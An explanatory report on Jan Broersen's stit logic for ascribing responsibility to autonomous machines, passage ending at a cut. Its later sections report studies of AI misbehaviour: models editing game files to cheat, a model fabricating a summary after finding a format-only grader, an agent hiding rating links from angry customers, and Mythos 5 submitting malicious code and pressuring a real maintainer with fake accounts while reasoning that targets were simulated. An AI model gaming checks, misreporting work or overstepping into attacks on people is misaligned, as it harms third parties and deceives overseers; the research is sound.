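# Jan Broersen on ascribing responsibility to autonomous machines

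## Broersen's question and his argument in outline

Jan Broersen is professor of logical methods in artificial intelligence (AI) at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. His background is in mathematics, logic and computer science, and according to his university staff profile, *Prof. dr. ir. Jan Broersen*, he studies AI from a humanities perspective. From March 2014 to March 2019 he led Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), a project funded by the European Research Council. Utrecht University also lists his 2021–2024 project on using AI to help people carry out their own intentions.

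Broersen asks who is responsible for what an autonomous machine does, meaning one that selects its actions without a person directing each one. He holds that a formal logic can state the conditions of responsibility exactly enough for a computer to check them. He thinks this check should lead back to the people who designed how the machine forms its intentions, and he does not conclude that today's machines deserve blame as people do.

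### Delegation and lost liabilities

The 2014 founding statement of REINS lists the kinds of device it covers: medical, military and transport robots, financial trading programs, pacemakers, and automated surveillance and early warning systems. When people give such devices tasks that carry responsibilities, they risk "losing track of our indirect legal and moral liabilities". The liabilities are indirect because the device does the harm, and the person who may have to answer for it built, sold, set up or switched on the device.

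On its blog, the REINS project noted that a 2013 bus accident in Boston raised questions about the responsibility of navigation devices, and with them of their manufacturers, designers and sellers. Both TomTom and Garmin became targets because it was unclear whose device had been in use. The bus had a human driver, who was an obvious candidate for responsibility. For a self-driving car, which has no such driver, REINS asked who is responsible if something goes wrong, and to what extent.

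In its founding statement, REINS declared, but did not argue, that "ultimately only the human operators and designers can be responsible" for what an autonomous system chooses and does. The project thus assumed that responsibility ends with people, and set out to find which people are responsible and in what way. Utrecht University also lists a 2015 article by Broersen, in Dutch, on responsible machines and "responsibility gaps", the usual name for harms that seem to call for blame although nobody can fairly be blamed.

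Broersen was motivated more by worry about people's faith in AI than about AI's power. In the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the project team wrote that warnings of an AI takeover have no ground and "vastly overestimate what AI is and will be capable of". The team saw the danger in the overestimation itself, because it encourages people to delegate responsibilities to machines that cannot handle them. Broersen had held this view from the start. In REINS's *The threats of AI in the news again* (2014), he complained that nobody had explained to him why an "intelligence explosion" should occur, and added that outsourcing responsibilities was reason enough to worry without one.

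Broersen held that view in the 2010s, and AI systems have since become far more capable than any he could have examined then. His forecast of what AI would be able to do is therefore the weakest part of his case, but his concern about delegation does not depend on that forecast. He wrote in REINS's *Dutch National TV* that outsourcing responsibilities is already dangerous with machines far less intelligent than people. It can remain dangerous with very capable ones, since a machine may perform a task superbly and still not be something anyone can fairly hold to account.

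### What "responsible" means

The word "responsible" has at least three senses. A hailstorm that ruins a harvest is *causally* responsible for the damage, but nobody blames it. A man who promised to drive his neighbour to the hospital and stayed in bed instead is *morally* responsible for her missed appointment, and he deserves blame even though no law obliged him to go. A delivery company is *legally* responsible when its courier dents a parked car on his rounds, and it may have to pay even if its managers chose and trained him with care. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist is at least causally responsible. The dispute is about whether the car, or anyone else, is also morally or legally responsible.

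Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca, a logician at Utrecht who developed much of the formal theory with Broersen, distinguishes two kinds of responsibility in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023). A judge investigates backward-looking responsibility when she wants to know who did a killing, while a student has forward-looking responsibility when an essay is due. Ramírez Abarca analyses the backward-looking kind, which was also the subject of a talk Broersen gave to a conference on legal information systems in 2016. Utrecht University records its title as "Formal semantics for backwards looking responsibility: who downed MH17?" MH17 was the passenger jet shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

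In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) give a working definition of this kind of responsibility as a relation between an agent and certain circumstances. The relation makes the agent open to blame or praise for those circumstances because of "its measure of involvement" in bringing them about. The act is always judged against a particular normative system, meaning a moral or legal code.

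Under this definition, responsibility can come in degrees because involvement does. Verdicts are also relative to a code. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to a hospital may be at fault under the traffic rules and praiseworthy under a moral code that puts life first. The same analysis can therefore cover moral and legal responsibility, with a different code for each. The agent in the definition need not be human. In the formal language an agent is a name on a finite list, so a logician can include a machine, its operator and its designer and ask the same questions about each. The notation cannot determine whether blaming the machine makes sense.

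Ramírez Abarca imagines a court case that shows why he wants such precise definitions. A judge in Texas presides over a first-degree murder trial in which the prosecution seeks the death penalty. The defendant drove into a traffic officer who was holding a stop sign while schoolchildren crossed the street, killing the officer and severely injuring some of the children. Nobody disputes that she was driving. Whether it was murder, a lesser crime or an accident could depend on what she knew and what she meant to do.

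### The argument in four premises

Broersen and his collaborators made the claims below in separate texts, from the founding statement of 2014 to the definition of 2022. This report reconstructs a single argument from them.

1. To ascribe responsibility for an outcome is to answer separate questions about what an agent caused, what it knew and what it intended.
2. A logic of action can define each of these exactly.
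3. If someone represents a machine's decision-making in that logic, a computer can check the answers.
4. People designed the mechanism by which the machine forms its intentions, so the check leads back from a bad outcome to them.

If all four hold, formal analysis can be used to ascribe responsibility in settings with autonomous machines without treating the machine as the ultimate bearer of blame.

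In an invented case, a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller and raises the dose whenever a sensor reports pain. The sensor fails, the pump keeps raising the dose, and the patient dies. Investigators first ask whether the pump caused the overdose, whether it had the information that the dose had become dangerous, and whether it aimed at a dangerous dose. A logician writes each question as a formula, and a program tests the formulas against a model of the pump, the ward and the hospital's rules. Suppose the program finds that the pump caused the overdose while pursuing pain relief, and that nothing in the pump's records marked the dose as dangerous. The investigators then turn to whoever gave the pump that goal and set no upper limit on the dose.

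**Separate questions.** The distinction between causing, knowing and intending comes from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, who use what they call Broersen's three categories. *Causal responsibility* concerns who the "material author" of a circumstance is, *informational responsibility* whether that author acted consciously, and *motivational responsibility* whether the author acted intentionally. Their requirements can be called the causal, epistemic and intentional conditions. According to Ramírez Abarca, Broersen derived the categories from his 2011 analysis of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that most crimes require and that comes in grades such as purpose, knowledge and recklessness. This origin in criminal law lends some support to the premise that the three questions are separate, since courts have long treated what a defendant did and what went on in her mind as separate things to prove.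 It also means that the categories were developed with human defendants in mind.

**Exact definitions.** The same 2022 paper presents the logic, which belongs to the family of stit logics, whose basic statement is that an agent "sees to it that" something is the case. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add symbols for knowledge, belief, intention and several kinds of obligation, and combine them to define the categories. For example, they define knowingly causing something by combining knowing with seeing to it. Two people who accept the same model of a case must then reach the same verdict. They may still disagree about whether the formula for "intentionally" matches what a court or an ordinary person means by the word, and making the definitions more exact would not settle this.

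The plan to automate checks of responsibility dates from the REINS grant application. According to CORDIS, a program would take models of an intelligent system, its environment and a normative system, such as a body of law. It would then answer yes-or-no questions, known as decision problems, about responsibilities, liabilities and risks. REINS planned to borrow two methods that engineers already used to verify that systems behave as specified. In model checking, a program works through the possible states of a system to see whether a given statement holds, while in theorem proving it derives the statement from axioms. The project planned to translate its own logics into related ones for which fast tools existed. It also planned to cover groups of agents acting together and responsibility graded by probability.

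The "if" in this premise is a demanding condition. The team stated in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* that the method "presupposes a symbolic approach to AI programming". Symbolic AI consists of explicit rules and representations that people can read. Most current AI is based on trained neural networks, whose behaviour is encoded in numerical weights. Nobody can simply copy a network's goals and beliefs from its weights into a formula. Someone would first have to build a symbolic model of the network and show that the model is faithful to it.

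In the last step of the argument, also taken from the final report, the team wrote that responsibility checking has to focus on the "intention forming mechanisms" of intelligent systems and on their role in tracing responsibility from wrong outcomes to the mechanisms' designers. This step rests on the idea that a machine's goals come from people. A chess program "has no goals: we have", Broersen wrote in REINS's *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018). He held a similar position after the project ended. Studium Generale Maastricht University's *Responsible Machines?* (2022), the announcement of a public lecture, describes him as arguing that machine responsibility differs from human responsibility, and that this difference obliges people to program their machines responsibly.

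This premise matters most to the conclusion and has the least support of the four. Operators appear alongside designers in the founding statement, but only designers appear in the final report, and in the pump case a nurse who ignored an alarm would surely belong in the inquiry. The argument also skips a step. The fact that a programmer wrote the pump's rule shows that she contributed to the overdose, but not that she knew the rule could kill, let alone that she wanted it to. Under Broersen's own categories, someone would have to ask the three questions again about her, and might find that she did no more than contribute.

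### Two aims and what became of them

REINS aimed both to check responsibility and to give machines moral and legal reasoning of their own, a field usually called machine ethics. Unlike checking responsibility, the second aim requires the machine to work out what it ought to do before anything has gone wrong.

Broersen uses deontic logic for this, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In Utrecht University's *Unboxing the black box of AI*, he gives the example of a self-driving car that has to decide whether it may break traffic laws when a passenger must reach a hospital to survive. The final report sketches how a machine might handle such conflicts. Programmers would give it defeasible rules, which hold unless a weightier rule overrides them, and the weights would shift with the "moral feedback" it gets from the people around it. The machine could also acquire new rules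 by inductive logic programming, a technique from the 1990s that generalises from positive and negative examples.

Broersen has no objection to machines that learn, provided they learn readable rules. He did object to training a moral agent on data alone, which he called a mistake in REINS's *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?* (2018). He argued that such systems copy and probably magnify the biases of whoever supplies the training examples, and that they are good at statistical relations but bad at causal ones. He thought the biggest error was to suppose that morality is whatever a huge set of moral examples has in common. His preference for rules connects the two aims, because a responsibility checker could read a machine that reasons with explicit rules.

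The REINS project did not produce the checker. In 2014 its goal was a formal blueprint for a prototype. By the closing conference, the organisers described that goal as having evolved into a more general one, to understand the concepts involved in responsibility and find formal models for them. They still thought their model-driven approach was more likely to succeed than any data-driven one, but had become interested in combining the two. According to the final report, the project produced "initial answers" to both problems and several stit-based formalisms that can represent responsibility, but the programming "had to be left to future work".

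Four years after the project ended, much of that work remained to be done. Ramírez Abarca still listed among the open tasks whether his logic was suitable for implementation and whether it was decidable, meaning that a single procedure could determine, for every formula, whether it can be true.

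## Causing, knowing and intending as formal conditions

Stit logic represents time as a tree, with a single past and a future that branches into the different ways things may go. Logicians call a point in the tree a *moment* and a complete path through it a *history*. Many histories run through one moment because several futures are still open there.

An agent acts by narrowing down these futures. At each moment, the model divides the histories into groups, one for each action the agent can take. Taking an action rules out every history outside its group. Other agents and chance determine which of the remaining histories occurs. Agent *a* "sees to it that" a statement φ is true, written [a]φ, if φ holds on every history the action leaves open.

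In an invented case, a hospital robot can dispense a drug at once or scan the bottle's label first. A pharmacist labelled the bottles earlier and may have swapped two labels. Dispensing at once is safe if the labels are right but gives the patient an overdose if they are wrong. Scanning is safe either way. The labels are in fact wrong, and the robot dispenses at once. Given the wrong labels, every history in which it does so contains an overdose, so the robot saw to it that the patient got one.

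A logician represents knowledge by linking the situations that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in all of them. The robot can tell that it is dispensing, but not whether the labels are right. Dispensing is harmless in one of the two situations it cannot tell apart, so the robot did not *knowingly* see to the overdose, and K[a]φ is false.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent an agent's intentions as a collection of sets of situations, with one set for each intention. The agent intends φ, written Iφ, if φ is true throughout one of these sets. Any two sets must overlap, which keeps the agent's intentions consistent. Whoever builds the model chooses the sets, and the logic does not derive them from the agent's behaviour or inner workings. It also leaves open whether real machines have anything that corresponds to K and I.

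### Six modes and four degrees of blame

In their 2022 paper, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen combine these symbols into six basic modes of responsibility. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Condition | Active: contributing | Passive: letting it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]φ | φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ |
| Epistemic | K[a]φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ |
| Intentional | I[a]φ | φ ∧ I¬[a]¬φ |

The passive causal formula means that φ happened and the agent did not see to it that φ would not happen. The formulas below it add that the agent held back knowingly, or intentionally. They would apply to a nurse who watches the robot reach for the wrong bottle and says nothing.

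Whether a mode brings blame depends on what the agent ought to have done. The model gives every history a value under the moral or legal code in force, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all its best actions have in common. "Best" has a different meaning for each of three kinds of ought. For the *objective* ought, the best actions are determined by the facts, known or not. For the *subjective* ought, an action counts among the best unless an alternative is better across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. For the *doxastic* (belief-based) ought, the best action has the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

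When an agent fails to prevent an outcome it ought to have prevented, blame is lowest if it failed neither knowingly nor intentionally, low if it failed intentionally but unknowingly, medium if it failed knowingly but unintentionally, and highest if it failed both knowingly and intentionally. The formula printed for the low degree contradicts itself, but the explanation beside it is clear.

In the robot's choice, dispensing might be worth 10 if the labels are right and −100 if they are wrong, while scanning is worth 8 either way because it takes time. The robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the labels being wrong. The expected value of dispensing is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, against 8 for scanning, so by the doxastic ought the robot should have scanned. It should also have scanned by the objective ought, since the labels were wrong. The subjective ought requires neither action,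 because scanning is better if the labels are wrong and dispensing is better if they are right.

The robot caused the overdose, but not knowingly and, if it was aiming at quick pain relief, not intentionally either. By the knowledge test alone, it gets the lowest degree of blame. But it was reckless to take a one-in-ten risk of a severe overdose to save the time a scan would take, and only the doxastic ought accounts for that risk. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen allow that different combinations of oughts may raise or lower blame, but they do not say by how much.

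The doxastic ought also distinguishes the robot from agents who deserve an excuse. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) describe an anaesthetist, inspired by the film *The Verdict*, whose patient ate an hour before admission. Because a mistake in the chart hides this, she gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. She satisfies the same modes as the robot, because she caused the death without knowing or intending it. But she had good reason to think it far more likely that the patient's stomach was empty, and giving the anaesthetic had the highest expected value. She therefore did what she should have done according to the doxastic ought. The subjective ought gives no answer in her case either.

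Small changes to the robot's case raise the degree of blame. If the pharmacist sends a message that the labels are wrong and the robot dispenses anyway to keep to its schedule, it knowingly causes the overdose, and blame is at the middle degree. If someone has also given it the goal of poisoning the patient, blame is at the highest degree.

Changing the timing has a stranger effect. Suppose the robot commits itself to dispensing first and the pharmacist attaches the labels afterwards, with the same 0.1 chance of a mix-up. Dispensing now leaves open both a safe history and a fatal one, so the robot no longer sees to the overdose. But the robot knows it isn't ruling an overdose out, so it has knowingly let the overdose happen, which puts it at the middle degree of blame. The odds and stakes are the same as before, and it is hard to see why the order of events should matter so much morally.

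### Deriving grades of guilt from obligations

Broersen had already found a way to express recklessness in his paper on *mens rea*, published in 2011. The submitted version, *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009), starts from the grades in American criminal law: acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and strict liability, for which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. His idea was that each grade corresponds to violating a different kind of obligation.

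He introduced a symbol V for "a violation has occurred" and defined an obligation by what triggers V. The symbol φ stands for the lawful outcome, which in this example is that the patient gets a safe dose.

- Under strict liability, a violation occurs whenever the agent does not see to it that φ: ¬[a]φ leads to V.
- Under the obligation for recklessness, it occurs whenever the agent does not *knowingly* see to it that φ: ¬K[a]φ leads to V.
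- Under the obligation for knowing wrongdoing, it occurs only when the agent knowingly sees to the opposite: K[a]¬φ leads to V.

Broersen also defined a grade between recklessness and knowledge, for an agent that knowingly refrains from securing φ. He treated negligence as a variant of strict liability, because neither depends on what the agent itself knew. He left out "purposefully" because this logic had no symbol for intention. He modelled an agent that also knows the law by requiring that it knowingly bring about the violation.

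The robot is reckless by this definition because it violated its obligation by dispensing without knowing that doing so would be safe. The same is true of the anaesthetist and of any doctor who acts without certainty. The definition needs something like the doxastic ought to distinguish a risk worth taking from one that is not.

The formulas also do not fully reproduce the legal scale. Broersen described strict liability as the strongest kind of obligation, the one that allows the fewest excuses. Yet he noted that an obligation to see to something knowingly implies an obligation to see to it. The obligation for recklessness is therefore more demanding than strict liability, rather than a weaker form of it. A robot that dispenses without scanning violates the recklessness obligation even if the labels turn out to be right, in which case no overdose occurs and strict liability would not apply.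 That may still be a sensible rule against endangering people.

### Two faults and their repair

The six modes of 2022 have a problem with outcomes that nobody could have avoided. If φ is true on every history through a moment, it is true on every history that the agent's action leaves open, so [a]φ holds whatever the agent does. By this test, a robot sees to it that the sun will rise. The passive causal mode is weaker still. If φ happened, then the agent did not see to it that φ would not happen, so the second half of the formula adds nothing and everyone counts as passively responsible for everything that happens.

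Broersen had dealt with part of this in his *mens rea* paper. He imagined a man who is thrown off a building and kills a passer-by by landing on him. The man had no choice but to fall, so Broersen defined a "deliberative" version of seeing to it, which also requires that the outcome was not already inevitable. Ramírez Abarca went further in his 2023 paper, where either form of causal responsibility requires that the agent had an action available that would have guaranteed the opposite outcome. The epistemic and intentional conditions require that the agent could have done so knowingly.

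Ramírez Abarca acknowledged that this amounts to "leniency on blameworthy agents". Suppose the robot cannot scan, and its only alternative to dispensing is to call a nurse who catches nine out of ten mix-ups. The robot then cannot guarantee a safe dose, so under the revised definition it bears no responsibility for the overdose, even though calling the nurse would probably have prevented it.

The intentional mode has a different fault, which is that I[a]φ does not entail that φ happened or that the agent did anything to bring it about. In these models, an agent's intentions at a moment stay the same whichever action it takes. A robot that aims to poison the patient but scans and delivers a safe dose therefore still satisfies I[a]φ, where φ is the overdose. Describing an intentional *deed* requires both I[a]φ and [a]φ.

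The 2023 paper fixes this by requiring K[a]φ in addition to I[a]φ. Nobody can know something false, so the outcome must have happened and the agent must have seen to it. But this requirement is too strong. Suppose the robot wants the patient dead, thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the labels are wrong, and dispenses in the hope that they are. The labels are wrong, and the patient gets an overdose. The robot did not know it was causing an overdose, so by the 2023 definition it is only causally responsible, like a robot that meant no harm. Requiring [a]φ ∧ I[a]φ would have repaired the fault without this result.

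The 2023 paper also leaves out belief and the doxastic ought, which Ramírez Abarca listed as future work. Without them, the reckless robot and the excusable anaesthetist get the same verdict. His doctoral thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), which Broersen and the philosopher Hein Duijf supervised, covers belief along with knowledge, obligation and intention. The choice of components also affects how much a computer could check. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen gave a complete and decidable proof system for their 2021 logic, which has belief but no intention. Ramírez Abarca showed that his axioms for the 2023 logic, which includes intention, prove only valid formulas, but he did not show that they prove every valid formula.

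### The objection from causation

Naumov and Tao (2023) distinguish holding someone responsible because they made an outcome unavoidable, which is the stit approach, from holding them responsible because they could have prevented it, which is the counterfactual approach. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, objected that stit logic lacks counterfactuals and so will struggle with standard puzzles about causation. They were criticising a different stit theory of responsibility, but Broersen's causal condition uses the same basic operator.

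In one such puzzle, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Suzy clearly caused the shattering, although the bottle would have broken anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use *causal models*, in which equations state how each variable depends on others. They hold fixed that Billy did not throw, remove Suzy's throw, and find that the bottle survives, which makes her throw a cause. Under the 2022 stit definition she is also causally responsible. Under the 2023 definition she is not, because no action of hers would have guaranteed an intact bottle. By that definition, a hospital could free its robot of causal responsibility by installing a second robot that dispenses the same bottle whenever the first does not.

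In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) gives a counterexample to both stit definitions. Two assassins shoot at a victim. The faster bullet kills him, and he collapses before the slower one can hit. Only the assassin who fired the faster bullet caused the death. But each shot guaranteed that the victim would die, and neither assassin could have guaranteed his survival. Both assassins are therefore responsible under the 2022 definition, and neither is under the 2023 definition. A causal model can distinguish between the assassins because it has variables for which bullet hits.

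Defenders of stit logic can partly answer this by describing the outcome more finely, as "the victim dies from the slower bullet", which the slower assassin did not see to. This works, but it builds the causal answer into the description. Broersen's *mens rea* paper also has an operator for groups acting together, which can express the NESS test from legal theory. Under that test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An agent passes if some group containing it guarantees the outcome and the same group without it does not. The test handles cases in which several agents each contribute too little to guarantee a harm alone, but the slower assassin still qualifies as a cause.

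Another reply is to combine causal models with stit logic. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) credits stit theories, including that of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, with incorporating knowledge easily. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, proposes using causal models for causation and stit logic for parts of responsibility that causal models represent poorly. According to the thesis, few people have studied the connection between the two approaches. The proposal is sensible, since the objection is about causation and doesn't affect K and I. But it would mean giving up [a]φ as the definition of causing, and the other modes all contain [a].

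Causal models can also include an epistemic condition, which Beckers adds to his causal one. The agent must have believed that another action would make the outcome less likely or, if equally likely, would make the agent less likely to be its cause. The robot meets this condition because it put the risk of an overdose at 0.1 if it dispensed and at zero if it scanned. The clause about being the cause covers cases like a firing squad where each member is sure the others will shoot. Without it, nobody would be responsible for the death. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, so the anaesthetist could be responsible in his sense and still have an excuse.

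Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much the agent's action raised the probability of the outcome, and reduce it if the alternative was costly. If scanning costs 2 units more than dispensing and the modeller sets the weighting constant at 20, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.1 × (20 − 2)/20 = 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug by the probabilities he should have had, even if he honestly thinks the drug safe. The doxastic ought instead uses the agent's own probabilities. If the robot had put the chance of wrong labels below about 1.8 per cent, dispensing would have had the higher expected value, so an overconfident robot would have done as it ought.

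Causal models give critics of stit logic more precise tools for causation, but these critics have not settled on one definition. Beckers rejects the definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use because of cases like this one. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C, who shoots only if B does not, kills the prisoner. Under that definition, A's loading of the gun is part of a cause of the death, which Beckers considers a mistake.

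Recent work has moved towards dividing responsibility by degree. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two self-driving vehicles that approach a snowy junction, choose not to brake, and crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib divide the remaining 0.88 between the vehicles using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group. The first vehicle gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping.

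Neither vehicle is causally responsible under the 2023 stit definition. Neither alone guaranteed the crash, since the other might have braked and stopped, and neither could have guaranteed avoiding it. Mu and Najib also show that a computer can check statements about these degrees of responsibility using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is close to the automatic check sought in REINS, but it covers only causation. Their framework does not represent what the vehicles knew or intended, and they do not offer it as a theory of moral responsibility.

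## Whether a machine can know and intend

The formulas for the epistemic and intentional conditions can be applied to a thermostat as easily as to a surgeon, so whether a machine knows or intends anything has to be decided on grounds other than the logic.

A machine can also easily satisfy a formula about knowledge. When news outlets reported that three Nao robots had shown some self-consciousness, the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog called this a gross exaggeration. The robots had solved a puzzle in which each participant works out a fact about itself from what the others know, and a few familiar rules of logic are enough to solve it.

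### Goals and search spaces

Broersen discussed machine goals most fully in his 2018 post for REINS, a reply to Stephen Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives". Omohundro had argued that a system with a goal has reason to pursue anything that helps it reach that goal. On this view, even a chess program, given enough computing power, might try to acquire more of it or to remove people who stood in its way.

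Broersen began by claiming that the goal of winning belongs to the program's makers. People choose the algorithm and its search space, the set of possibilities it works through. He thought it made no difference whether they used hand-written rules, neural networks or simulated evolution, since all of these find good strategies inside a space that people defined.

He then accepted, for the sake of argument, that designers may take the intentional stance, which means describing a system as having beliefs and goals because this helps predict its behavior. He considered such descriptions useful but probably untrue.

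His main objection holds even if the program does have goals in that sense. He argued that a goal has meaning only within the search space for which people defined it. Winning at chess means reaching checkmate through legal moves, and no series of legal moves includes buying a computer or threatening the opponent. A chess program therefore cannot, by definition, pursue victory by such means.

Broersen conceded the objection that someone might build a chess player with a wider range of actions. For example, if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants were taught chess, it would not be surprising if it killed its opponent.

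Broersen conceded more here than he suggested. His argument is sound for a program whose makers have defined every action it can take. But an agent built on a language model can write any text and, once someone connects it to a computer, any command. Its makers set the limits of its search space, but they have not listed or even imagined most of the actions within those limits, so the agent can do something they never wanted without leaving that space.

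In a 2022 lecture announced by Studium Generale Maastricht University, Broersen planned to use autonomy, bias and choice to distinguish machine responsibility from human responsibility. The 2018 post suggests that one way to understand the difference is that people have their own goals, while a machine has only the goals someone gave it.

### Agents that cheat

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1 a losing position in tic-tac-toe. The opponent was threatening to complete two diagonals, and the model could block only one. The prompt described the game's files and listed the available actions, which included making a legal move, quitting and editing a file. No real game existed, and each model replied once with what it would do.

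When the prompt only set the aim of winning, o1 and r1 always chose a legal move, and o3-mini chose to edit a file 6 per cent of the time. When the prompt added that the player always finds a creative way to win, the rate of choosing to edit the file rose to 63 per cent for o1, 80 for o3-mini and 81 for r1. When told never to consider a losing move, the models quit the game in at least half of their replies.

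These results do not refute Broersen, because editing files was on the list of actions, which makes this a small-scale version of his drone example. They give Omohundro only limited support, because the goal of winning alone almost never led to cheating. The models also only stated what they would do, and the list may have given them the idea of editing files.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count a model as gaming its task if it scores well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. They note that other researchers had found similar behaviour in chess. Their own study covers eight settings, five without coding. In one setting, the model has to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only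 the format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

Every model they tested sometimes gamed its task in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems such as mathematics and coding. The trained versions gamed their tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

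This creates a problem for Broersen's claim that a program's goals are really those of its makers. Nobody at the developer wanted a summary of a missing article. The training that people designed probably produced the tendency to score well by any means, but this shows only that the makers caused the goal, and Broersen's argument works only if they hold it themselves.

### Knowledge in answers and in actions

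A more serious case tests the epistemic condition. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the language model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic, the model's developer, reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

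Broersen could also place this case under his concession, since the model could reach the internet. It is unclear whether the model *knowingly* attacked a real person. In its reasoning, it had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the model from just before it submitted the code, replacing the internet with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

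After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs that had the full 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Whether Mythos 5 knew, in the stit sense, that the maintainer was real depends on which situations it could tell apart, and somebody has to decide what counts as telling them apart. Judged by its answers, Mythos 5 could tell a real maintainer from a simulated one and so attacked knowingly, but judged by its actions it could not, because it did the same thing in either case.

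However, identical actions are weak evidence of ignorance. A burglar who does not care whether anyone is home will break in either way. The explicit ban had an effect, which shows that the summary could influence what the model did, so the model probably had not just overlooked the clarifications. On this evidence, indifference explains the model's actions better than ignorance does.

The model may also have had the fact available when answering questions but not used it when acting. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models they tested reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which the models attacked. Stit logic cannot represent this divided knowledge, because it defines knowledge so that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that definition, if Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real and that malicious code harms real maintainers,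 it knew that its attack was harmful, even if this never entered its reasoning.

The verdict also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch almost disappeared in three of the six.

The way Mythos 5 reached its view that the maintainer was simulated raises a further difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring that conclusion. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant proved there was a trap, although many human programmers use such files. Another was that the date, 2026, was a sign of fakery, although that was the correct year. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect, on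 what they say is indirect evidence, that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task.

Under the doxastic ought, a machine that talks itself into believing its victim is simulated may turn out to have done what it should, which is the same problem the overconfident robot raised. Courts, however, sometimes treat wilful blindness to a fact as equivalent to knowing it, as Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. To capture this, a logician would also have to represent how an agent arrived at its beliefs.

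The behaviour varies greatly between models. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

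### Readable rules

The final report on CORDIS links responsibility checking to symbolic AI, where actions, facts and goals are written down and an investigator can copy them into the model. Mythos 5 suggests that symbolic AI also has the advantage that a program's answers are more likely to match its actions if it uses the same stored facts for both.

Broersen rejected learning morality from examples for separate reasons. In a post for REINS, he responded to an article whose author proposed training AI to tell good from evil and then letting it teach people morality, on the grounds that a well-trained machine would be free of human bias. Besides the objection that machines copy their trainers' biases, Broersen argued that mistaking statistical relations for causal ones is itself a major source of bias. The AISI experiments add a reason he did not give, which is that a machine might learn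 to sort moral examples perfectly and still behave badly. Mythos 5 could often recognise a harmful act when asked about it, but this did not stop it from acting.

Broersen proposed using defeasible rules with adjustable weights instead. The hospital robot, for instance, might have one rule to relieve pain quickly and another never to dispense from an unscanned bottle. If nurses object each time the robot skips the scan, the weight of the scanning rule goes up. After an accident, an investigator can look up both weights and see why the robot acted as it did.

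Some of Broersen's own objections apply to this proposal. The nurses' feedback can carry their biases into the weights, just as training examples can carry bias into a network. A machine that adapts to approval may also learn to seek approval instead of acting well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested for something similar with a customer service agent, which could protect its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. Readable rules would make this easier to find, but would not prevent it.

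### Measuring a network

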